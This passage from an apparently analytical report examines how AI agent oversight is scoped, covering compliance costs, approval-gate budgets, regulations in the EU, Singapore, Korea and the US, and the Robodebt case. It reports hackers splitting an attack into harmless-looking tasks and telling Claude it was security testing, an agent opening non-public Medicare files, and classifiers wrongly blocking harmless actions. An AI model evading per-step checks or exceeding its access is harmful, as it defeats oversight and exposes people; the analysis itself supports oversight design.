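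The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the study to predict that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. The CEPS researchers who led the study objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that this figure applied the costs to all AI systems. They had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk and that companies already did some of the required work. With both adjustments, the study's yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €4.4 billion, including the cost of assessing products.

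The Center also claimed that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS suspects that it added €330,000 and €71,400, which together make the highest first-year cost for a company of 100 people with no quality system. Tech Monitor reports that the Center was describing businesses with up to 50 employees, and that a Commission official called the claim false. The study's first-year estimate for a company of 50 is €216,000 to €319,000, or €159,000 to €202,000 if it already has a quality system. The Center's figure is too high for the business it describes, but even the study's estimates are a lot for a small company.

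The remaining disagreement is about which companies would have to pay. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff argue that most companies making AI systems already have quality systems, so counting the cost of new ones would be "misleading". Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, says the debate depends on how many AI systems will be high-risk.

More recent cost estimates vary at least as much. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats an estimate of about €8,000 per system for documenting it and providing information. Based on a small survey, it estimates that total compliance and verification costs will be about 34% higher if agreed technical standards aren't ready. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article opposing the Act, cites a German AI Association figure of €300,000 a year.

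| What the estimate covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Documentation and information for one system | About €8,000 |
| Main requirements for one system | €29,277 a year |
| New quality system and one product, 100 employees | €193,000–330,050, then €71,400 a year |
| German AI Association's operating cost | €300,000 a year |

A firm outside the high-risk class avoids most of these costs, but how much it saves depends on what it would have done anyway. A company that already keeps good records and has a quality system may save a few thousand euros. One that would have built a quality system only to comply with the Act could save several hundred thousand. The UK government has also warned that counting only compliance costs leaves out wider effects, such as higher prices for consumers, a heavier burden on small firms and changes in public trust.

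Staying outside the class can still involve some paperwork. The Commission estimates that registering a system as exempt takes 2.5 hours and costs €100, at €40 an hour. In 2025 it proposed dropping this duty, which would save at most €148,500 a year across the EU. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability. Dropping the duty would save very little money, and without a register regulators would find it harder to notice companies that had wrongly exempted themselves.

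### What it costs to decide what is covered

A narrow regime still has to compare every action with its scope rule. Checking a fixed list costs almost nothing, but an AI classifier uses extra tokens on each call. Since August 2026, Anthropic has paid for these tokens itself instead of charging its Claude Code subscribers.

People also have to agree on the list. Waghmare and Sufi found 61 disagreements about approval. If two employees spent half an hour settling each one, they would use 61 hours of paid time in total, and they would have to reopen some of the cases when the tools changed.

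Automated scope rules also stop harmless actions. In tests with Google's office tools, *SafeClaw-R* (2026), a safety system for AI assistants, wrongly blocked or held seven of 205 safe actions (3.4%). One rule treated discarding a draft email as risky because the word "draft" triggered it, regardless of what the agent was doing with the draft. In a separate test, the system allowed all 1,010 harmless code samples.

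Narrowing what a classifier examines can reduce how often a system blocks legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026) tested a layered security system on 50 legitimate actions. The system blocked 18 when its classifier examined every type of action, but none when the types that the classifier often misjudged went straight to a more careful check. Some of the 18 blocks may have been due to chance variation in that second check, and zero blocks in 50 actions is still compatible with a true error rate of several percent.

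At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action. Anthropic considers this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did in Anthropic's earlier test, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block, so false alarms could account for most of the Gusto figure.

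Human reviewers also refuse harmless requests. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers refused between 8% and 14% of them, depending on the prompt, though half the requests they saw were dangerous, which may have made them suspicious. Even at the 3% rejection rate of Claude Code's users, an approver who reviewed all of the accounts agent's actions would refuse about 30 a day, while one who reviewed eight a day would refuse about one every four days.

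### A budget for the accounts agent

*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of oversight. For an agent that takes $N$ actions, of which people review $k$, it reduces to

$$C = c_A N + (c_H - c_A)k + \lambda E$$

Here $c_A$ is the cost of an action the agent takes alone, $c_H$ is the cost of one a person reviews, $E$ is the expected number of errors among unreviewed actions, and $\lambda$ is the cost of each error. The cost of maintaining the list has to be added separately.

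Suppose the approver costs $40 an hour and works 250 days a year. She spends six minutes on each of the eight covered actions under both broad and narrow review. Under broad review, she also spends 16.3 seconds on each of the other 992. Under narrow review, the scope rule wrongly holds 3.4% of those, or about 34 a day, and she spends 38.6 seconds clearing each one. An engineer who costs $80 an hour spends 40 hours writing the list and four hours a month updating it and settling disputes.

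| First-year cost | Broad review | Narrow review |
|---|---|---|
| Eight covered actions a day | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Other 992 actions a day | $44,916 | $0 |
| Harmless actions wrongly held | $0 | $3,646 |
| Writing and updating the list | $0 | $7,040 |
| **Total** | **$52,916** | **$18,686** |

Narrow review saves about $34,000, but the saving depends mainly on how long the approver spends on each ordinary action. At two seconds each, reviewing ordinary actions would cost $5,511 a year, and broad review would be about $5,000 cheaper than narrow review. The two cost the same at about 3.9 seconds. But under the attention model, an approver who spends two seconds on an action catches only about 3% of dangerous ones, so broad review is cheap only when it catches very few dangerous actions. Raising all wages by the same percentage would not change which regime is cheaper.

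The list takes about the same effort however busy the agent is, so whether it saves time overall depends on how much the agent does. Under these assumptions, an agent that takes fewer than about 170 ordinary actions a day doesn't save enough review time to offset that effort in the first year. A company with many small agents would need to share one list among them. The review times are medians from a short study, so a few slow decisions could make either regime take more time than estimated.

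The table leaves out waiting, interruptions and wrongful refusals, which would make broad review more expensive. It also leaves out $\lambda E$, the harm from errors that nobody reviews, which could make narrow review more expensive. In the earlier example, ten dangerous actions a year fell outside the covered set. Under the attention model, an approver who spent 16.3 seconds on each action would catch about 24% of them. Broad review would then be worth its extra $34,000 only if each of the ten would cause more than about $14,400 of preventable harm. A wrong ledger entry that went unnoticed until the company filed its taxes might cause that much, but a duplicated line in a draft report would cause far less.

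## Where have AI laws and official guidance drawn the line?

The accounts department chose its own scope rule, which AI law leaves it almost entirely free to do. Governments have mostly regulated whole uses of AI, such as hiring, or the developers of the largest models. Rules about single actions are mainly voluntary guidance, and some of the most detailed guidance comes from Singapore.

### Guidance on individual actions

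IMDA's examples of high-stakes actions include editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, and anything that could make the company liable. Its examples of irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. IMDA also suggests human approval for unusual behaviour, such as a delivery agent choosing a route twice as long as the median, and for anything a user has asked to approve personally. The unusual-behaviour trigger can catch errors that a rule about harm would miss, because a long route may be harmless but still be a sign that something has gone wrong.

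The guidance is less clear about small payments. One passage lists payments as irreversible without giving a minimum, while another gives a payment "above a predefined amount" as an example of a critical step. Following the first passage would send all five of the accounts agent's daily payments to a person, while following the second might send none.

IMDA also points out that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates obligations, as a contract or sale does. An agent that accepts an order by mistake can delete the record, but the company may still owe the customer the goods.

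Companies have applied this guidance in different ways. In one of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs approval to edit them. Approval to edit lasts only for the session, while approval for a shell command is permanent for the project or command. This is odd, because a shell command can do far more lasting damage than an edit. CodeBuddy partly compensates by asking again when an approved command looks suspicious.

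Terminal 3, a data privacy company, sets limits before its payroll agent starts work. Each month the human resources director authorises a maximum total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and the hardware blocks anything outside the authorisation. If salaries came to $400,000 and the margin were 5%, the cap would still allow $20,000 in overpayments.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out priorities for AI safety research, with contributions from more than 100 people from 13 countries. A companion report on agents recommends that humans make decisions at points "calibrated to the risk, reversibility, and sensitivity of the action". The Consensus describes itself as scientific and "not a policy document", so it is not binding.

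The companion report would let companies relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is easier to defend for actions that a company can undo. If the accounts agent made 300 payments without a mistake, which would take about 12 weeks, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. With 1,250 payments a year, that would mean 12 or 13 wrong payments a year.

Bengio and colleagues also describe a proposal from Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together. If the stacks work, a company could shorten its list of covered actions by making more of them reversible.

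In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework it developed with financial and technology companies. SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an AI agent makes and the execution of that decision, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). Fintech News Singapore lists four possible results: the system executes the action, rejects it, sends it to a person, or lets it proceed but flags it for monitoring.

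SAFR therefore applies automated checks to every action but can leave only a few for people to review. It would check all 1,000 of the accounts agent's daily actions, but the company's own rules would determine how many reached the approver. Two banks could both follow SAFR and send very different payments to a person for approval.

The framework is voluntary and creates no legal duty today, but lawyers differ on what companies should expect later. Baker McKenzie stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of future guidance. Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* reasonably advises companies to assume that inspectors will eventually ask about it, because earlier MAS frameworks also began as voluntary guidance and later shaped supervision.

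### Binding rules on decisions

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has restricted some automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The law's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human involvement.

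A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, another law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human review of the decision and contest it. This differs from an approval gate because the review may happen only after the decision, and only if someone complains.

Guidelines from European data protection authorities treat a "prolonged or permanent" effect as one sign that a decision is significant. A permanent effect therefore makes Article 22 of the GDPR more likely to apply, but a temporary effect can also be serious enough.

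Because the article covers only decisions that are solely automated, a company can avoid it by having a person decide. The guidelines require that person's involvement to be meaningful, so someone who approves every recommendation by reflex would not count. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

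The EU AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches comes closest to an approval gate written into law. The Act specifies what is covered, so nobody has to judge how serious a particular match is. The check becomes compulsory in December 2027, along with the Act's other duties for listed high-risk uses. Its exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum is significant because a wrong match in those settings can lead to detention.

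### Lists of high-risk uses

A system in one of the EU AI Act's eight listed areas can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act gives four situations in which the exemption may apply: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Sorting job applications by date would probably qualify, but scoring the applicants would not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

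The system's provider decides whether an exemption applies and must record its reasons before putting the system on the market. Regulators can overrule that decision and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the duties.

Irreversibility plays a small part in the EU AI Act. When the European Commission considers adding a use to the Act's list of high-risk uses, it must take into account how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. The Act specifies that harm to health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. Such harm therefore does not become easily reversible just because a company can correct its own records.

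Providers of high-risk systems must report any "serious incident" to regulators. For critical infrastructure, the definition requires a "serious and irreversible disruption", which is a stricter test than the Rio Declaration's precautionary principle, where damage need only be serious or irreversible. Read literally, this test might exclude a power cut that ended after a day, though the incident could still qualify if someone died or suffered serious harm to their health.

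South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines "high-impact AI" as systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas, including energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and loan decisions. Operators must check in advance whether their systems are covered and can ask the science ministry to confirm. Operators of covered systems must manage the risks, explain the system's results as far as they can, protect users and provide human supervision.

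A company that is unsure whether it falls within the class benefits from asking the ministry, but one that would prefer to stay outside has less reason to ask.

### "High-impact AI" in the US government

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which requires US federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, a use is high-impact if it can serve as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

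Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess and monitor their effects, train staff, build in fail-safes and provide a way to appeal. They had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the systems.

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 federal inventory contains 3,611 AI uses across 56 agencies. An independent rebuild of the data, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), counts 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. Agencies presumed another 110 were high-impact but then decided they were not. The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense, parts of the intelligence community and other uses the government keeps secret.

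GovExec reports that the number of federal AI uses more than doubled from 1,757 in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a smaller increase because the 2024 inventory eventually reached 2,133 uses, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The 1,757 figure probably predates late submissions, since BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* notes that departments including Transportation and Education were missing from the first consolidated list.

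The covered share fell from about 16% in 2024, when the Biden administration used the categories "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". Much of the drop may come from changes in what agencies reported. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, mainly because it began to include research projects, and only one of the 425 is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%. If the 110 uses that agencies decided to exclude had also counted, the share would have been higher than in 2024.

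Those exclusions depend heavily on the phrase "principal basis". Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies relied on it to explain why a use was not high-impact, and she called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, said it can be hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision process.

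Friedler's test would be easier to apply but would cover far more tools. A search engine that finds an old case file is part of the process whenever an official reads the file before deciding. Covering every such tool would undo much of the narrowing, so a better test might be whether a different AI output would often have changed the decision.

Several agencies reclassified systems around the April deadline, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Environmental Protection Agency removed a records management system from the high-impact class, and the Energy Department did the same with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These changes may have corrected earlier misclassifications, since an AI office assistant doesn't obviously decide anyone's rights. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has most of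 the government's high-impact uses, reported safeguards for 90 that were in operation and either retired four others or moved them back to development.

The Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory months late, moving only one use up into the high-impact class and downgrading a few others. It said it downgraded a database of visa applicants because the system was an advanced search function and not a principal basis for decisions. FedScoop found that the department gave no reason for downgrading a mobile identity service for travellers and deleted the safeguards it had previously described.

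Agencies can also ask their chief AI officer to waive a safeguard, for example when it would unacceptably impede a critical operation. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to report any waivers they grant. FedScoop identified the Energy Department as one of the few agencies using a waiver. That waiver exempts a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, but the tool did not need the exemption because the department had classed it as not high-impact.

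Agencies avoided the 2025 memorandum's requirements far less often through waivers than by deciding that a use was not high-impact, which they did 110 times. They have reason to prefer reclassification because it removes the duties altogether, while a waiver leaves the system in the high-impact class and draws attention to the missing safeguard.

Under the earlier Biden rules, agencies more often asked for extra time. BABL AI reports that OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses in 2024. Agencies had told OMB they were struggling with tasks such as independent evaluations and impact assessments.

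### One hiring tool under five sets of rules

Suppose a tool scores job applicants and a recruiter looks at the scores before deciding whom to interview. The EU AI Act would class the tool as high-risk, because recruitment is on its list of high-risk uses and scoring applicants involves profiling. South Korea also lists hiring. Whether the GDPR's rule on automated decisions applied would depend on how much the recruiter relied on the scores.

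A US federal agency could probably use the same tool without M-25-21's extra safeguards. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised that AI used to help evaluate applicants is unlikely to fall into the category that requires them, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

Singapore's guidance would keep the tool in use and assign people to particular steps. In another of IMDA's case studies, the recruitment software company X0PA calls hiring a high-impact area and requires a person to draw up the shortlist and make the final selection.

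The EU and US answers differ partly because their tests require different amounts of influence. If AI scores accounted for 30% of a recruiter's decision, they would materially influence it but would hardly be its principal basis. The result may be equally final for the applicant under both tests, since she can't easily get the job once someone else has started it.

### Laws about catastrophic harm

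California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. It focuses on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

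The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Developers use these thresholds to decide which risks to assess and describe, and they do most of this work before any harm occurs. Nobody checks each tool call to see whether it will kill more than 50 people, the way an approval gate checks a purchase against a spending limit.

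The strictest duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about their models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

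New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The agreed version uses the $500 million revenue test and focuses on transparency, but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

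The size limits partly conflict with the economic case for regulation. In Shavell's model, firms with few assets take too little care, but exempting low-revenue developers gives the lightest duties to the firms that may have this problem most. Few small firms can afford to train a frontier model, which limits the exemption's effect in practice, though a well-funded laboratory could train one before it had any products to sell.

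### Why California narrowed its approach

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a tougher bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
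|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | At least 100 dead or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
| Size test | Model cost over $100 million to train | Heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Over $100 million in computing costs |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care and be able to shut the model down | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish safety plans and withhold unreasonably risky models |

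Legislators narrowed SB 1047 before it was vetoed. Opponents had argued that the bill would make developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and so discourage startups and the release of open models. In response, legislators raised the threshold for firms that adapt an existing model, so that a firm spending less than $10 million on the adaptation would not become responsible for a new covered model. They also limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

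Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's strict standards did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and would apply even to a large model's basic functions.

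Those objections are reasons to regulate uses or actions, but SB 53 kept the training threshold and added a revenue test, so it didn't solve the problem of dangerous small models. It made a larger change to developers' duties, replacing requirements to prevent harm and accept audits with requirements to publish plans and report incidents. An early version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

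An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto gave the new approach some support. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and warned against relying on training compute alone.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, partly because it spared smaller companies unnecessary burdens. It called the training threshold an acceptable starting point but acknowledged that the threshold might miss some powerful models. Anthropic stood to benefit from the law, since it already published a safety framework and its large competitors would have to do the same. Industry opponents wanted a single federal standard instead of separate state laws. People who had supported SB 1047 saw the loss of the audits as a serious weakness, because a published framework is much less useful if nobody outside the company checks whether the company follows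 it.

SB 53's lighter duties seem to have done more than its narrow scope to make it acceptable, since SB 1047 was also limited to a few very large models and extreme harms, and it failed. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, he had also had another year of debate and a report from his own experts, which may also have helped.

### Who decides what is covered?

The regimes differ in how much judgement they leave to the companies and agencies they cover.

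| Regime | Trigger | Unit | Who classifies | Main duty | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework (voluntary) | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual steps, or the user's choice | Action | Company | Human approval | Steps that match no trigger |
| SAFR (voluntary) | Any proposed action | Action | Financial institution | Automated check, sometimes human review | Systems that only recommend |
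| GDPR, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant effect | Decision | Company, subject to regulators and courts | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Decisions with meaningful human involvement |
| EU two-person check | Remote biometric match | Identification | The law | Two separate confirmations | Some policing, migration, border and asylum uses |
| EU high-risk rules | Product safety or a listed use | Use | Provider, subject to regulators | Risk management, records and human oversight | Low-risk tasks, military uses |
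| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Significant effect in a listed area | Use | Operator, who can ask the ministry | Risk management, explanation and human supervision | Defence and national security |
| M-25-21 | Principal basis for a significant decision or action | Use | Agency | Testing, monitoring and appeals | National security systems |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Training compute, with a revenue test | Model and developer | Developer, using fixed numbers | Safety framework and incident reports | Models below the compute threshold |

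Irreversibility is most prominent in guidance about actions. Someone can check whether the data in a particular deletion is backed up, but hiring includes some steps that are easy to undo and others that are not, so it is hard to call the whole use reversible or irreversible. This may be why laws about uses and developers rely mainly on the size or kind of harm. The $1 billion loss in the state laws doesn't have to be unrecoverable, although a model that has escaped control is an irreversible problem if nobody can regain control of it.

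Fixed numbers leave less room for self-serving classification. A developer can dispute whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" more easily than it can dispute its annual revenue. Most of the other regimes leave the initial classification to the party that would have to do the extra work. The consequences of getting it wrong vary: the EU can impose fines, while IMDA's framework has no penalty.

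M-25-21 would be fairly easy to strengthen by having an outside office check agencies' classifications, as OIRA did with regulations after 1993. The office could start with the 110 uses that agencies decided were not high-impact, and with later downgrades such as Homeland Security's traveller identity service.

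## Which harms are left uncovered?

A regime that reviews only irreversible or high-impact actions does not cover harm from other actions. That harm can come from many small errors, or from permitted steps that together do something irreversible. An agent can also hurt people without changing anything in the system it uses, and society can slowly come to depend on AI in ways that are hard to undo.

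### Many small errors

Suppose a retailer's agent handles refund requests from 500,000 customers in a year and wrongly refuses 2% of them a $40 refund. The customers lose

$$500{,}000 \times 0.02 \times \$40 = \$400{,}000$$

The retailer's approval gate holds any payment of $250,000 or more, so it would stop a single mistaken payment of that size. It would never hold a refusal, even though the refusals cost customers more than that in total. If the requests arrive evenly through the year, the customers' losses pass $250,000 in mid-August.

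A lower threshold wouldn't help much, because it would have to fall to $40, and the gate would then hold every refund decision. A gate on payments would also miss the refusals at any threshold, since refusing a refund involves no payment.

The retailer can reverse each refusal by paying the customer the next day, but only if somebody notices the mistake. If 10% of the customers complain and get their money, the other 90% still lose $360,000 in total. Many will reasonably decide that $40 isn't worth an hour on the phone, so their loss is final in practice.

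Software also repeats its mistakes more consistently than people do. A clerk who misreads one receipt will probably read the next one correctly, but an agent with the wrong rule about gift receipts may refuse every customer who has one until an engineer corrects the rule.

### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, is the best-documented case of small errors adding up. It used a fixed arithmetic rule, not AI, but it is a useful comparison because it made the same kind of decision hundreds of thousands of times and a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, later worked out what had happened.

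According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), before Robodebt the Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. A mismatch was only a reason to look closer. Each year, officers reviewed only the 20,000 or so files with the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the people concerned and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay details.

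Robodebt removed most of that review and initially targeted 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. It worked as follows.

1. The system compared the employer's figure with the person's own declarations.
2. If they differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain it or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often a whole year.
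4. If the averaged income for any fortnight was above the amount at which benefits start to fall, the system treated the person as overpaid and raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty.
5. The department recovered the money from current benefits, tax refunds or repayment plans, and sent debt collectors after people who didn't respond.

A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half, correctly declaring no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her earnings come to A$500 a fortnight, so the system would wrongly calculate that she had earned A$6,500 while on benefits.

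Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so averaging was reliable only for people with steady pay. The department had evidence of this before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. The summary does not give the size of the differences, some of which may have been small.

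Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, also warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and claimed that the way the government assessed income would not change. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

In the 2015 Robodebt pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the Commission's conclusion that, at full scale, about 60% of cases could therefore be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Despite the pilot results, the department expanded the scheme in September 2016 from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, as many cases as its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

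The letters left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online. Some people had to account for earnings from five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, the system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online process.

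### Correcting debts one at a time

People could challenge a Robodebt, and some won. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts because averaged income was not enough to prove that someone owed money. That reasoning applied to every debt based only on averaging, but the department corrected only the individual cases, as the tribunal directed, and otherwise ignored the decisions. The tribunal made this easier by not publishing its first-level rulings.

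The same thing happened in the Federal Court in 2019. Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt of one applicant, Ms Masterton. The department recalculated her debt to zero in the hope of ending the case, rather than defend averaging and get a ruling on it.

The Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. According to extracts published by Self Employed Australia, the Commission found that these deaths may have led the department to review the individual cases internally, but never led to a substantive review of the scheme.

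The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) approved compensation and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average claim was about A$4,070, and the average recovery was about A$1,970.

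A gate with a $5,000 limit would have let the average claim through. The debts would also have looked reversible, because money could be refunded and unpaid debts cancelled, as the government later agreed to do. But Beach wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts, and that no amount of money could adequately compensate for the suffering.

Robodebt is weaker evidence that a narrow scope causes harm. Senior officials already had legal advice and test results showing the scheme was unsound, so they might have ignored a broader review as well. A rule could also have treated the scheme's launch as one high-impact decision, in which case its size would have been obvious. The case is much stronger evidence that an agency can keep correcting individual mistakes without fixing the process that produces them.

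### Permitted steps with an irreversible result

Suppose a maintenance agent may delete an old backup without approval, because the live database still exists. It may also overwrite the live database, because there is a backup. If it deletes the only backup and then overwrites the database, nobody can recover the old data.

A scope rule that judges each action separately cannot catch this combination without also stopping harmless actions. Let $g(a)$ be the rule's answer for action $a$. If

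$$g(\text{delete backup}) = g(\text{overwrite database}) = \text{pass}$$

then both steps pass in either order. To catch the dangerous sequence, the rule would have to hold one of the two steps every time. If the agent deletes a backup 20 times a month and the dangerous sequence occurs once a year, the approver would see 240 deletions, of which one needed stopping.

A better rule would check that a usable backup exists before allowing the overwrite. The decision would then depend on the agent's earlier actions as well as the overwrite itself. This works if the last step does the damage and the gate has access to the relevant facts.

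Reviewing actions one at a time does not work when the danger is spread across separate disclosures. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together would uniquely identify 87% of people in the United States. An agent could send each of these in a different report about the same supposedly anonymous patients, and an approver who read the reports separately might reasonably approve all three. The problem is worse if three different agents send the reports and no approver sees more than one report.

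In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The hackers divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Scanning a network or checking a password can be ordinary work for a security company, so the purpose was much clearer from the whole sequence than from most of its steps. This is Anthropic's own account, and the hackers split the work deliberately, but checking each step separately can also miss harm when an agent combines steps by accident.

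Showing approvers the earlier steps helps them catch dangerous requests, but in Hossain and colleagues' study it more than doubled the time they took.

Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls appear irreversible, but it judged each call separately, so the figure may leave out calls that are irreversible only in combination. In the backup example, both calls might have counted as reversible.

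### Harm that changes no records

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A gate that stopped only payments, deletions and outgoing messages would have let the agent open them, and a later check for altered data would have found no changes.

The seriousness of such an incident depends on what the files contain and whether the agent copies or repeats any of it. Reversibility is also a poor guide to risk here. Executing cryptocurrency trades is usually irreversible, but in Anthropic's study it had an average risk score of 2.2 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records. The scores are rough comparisons, and the trades may have been simulated, but a rule based on reversibility alone would rank the trades above the record retrieval.

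A company could hold every read for approval, but agents read constantly. The accounts agent called the ledger 40 times for one draft report. Holding only reads of particular sensitive records would take less work, provided someone knew where all those records were.

Advice can also do harm without changing any records. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. The airline refused him the discount, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

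Under a strict reading of IMDA's guidance, every answer from a customer chatbot would need approval, because sending a communication is irreversible. No company could run a useful chatbot that way, so narrow regimes have to leave out ordinary conversation, even though customers may rely on it when they spend money or make medical decisions.

The harm can be much worse than a lost discount. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide over months of conversation. OpenAI has denied responsibility. If the allegations are right, the harm was irreversible and severe, but it came from conversations in which the system made no payment and deleted nothing.

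### Slow social change

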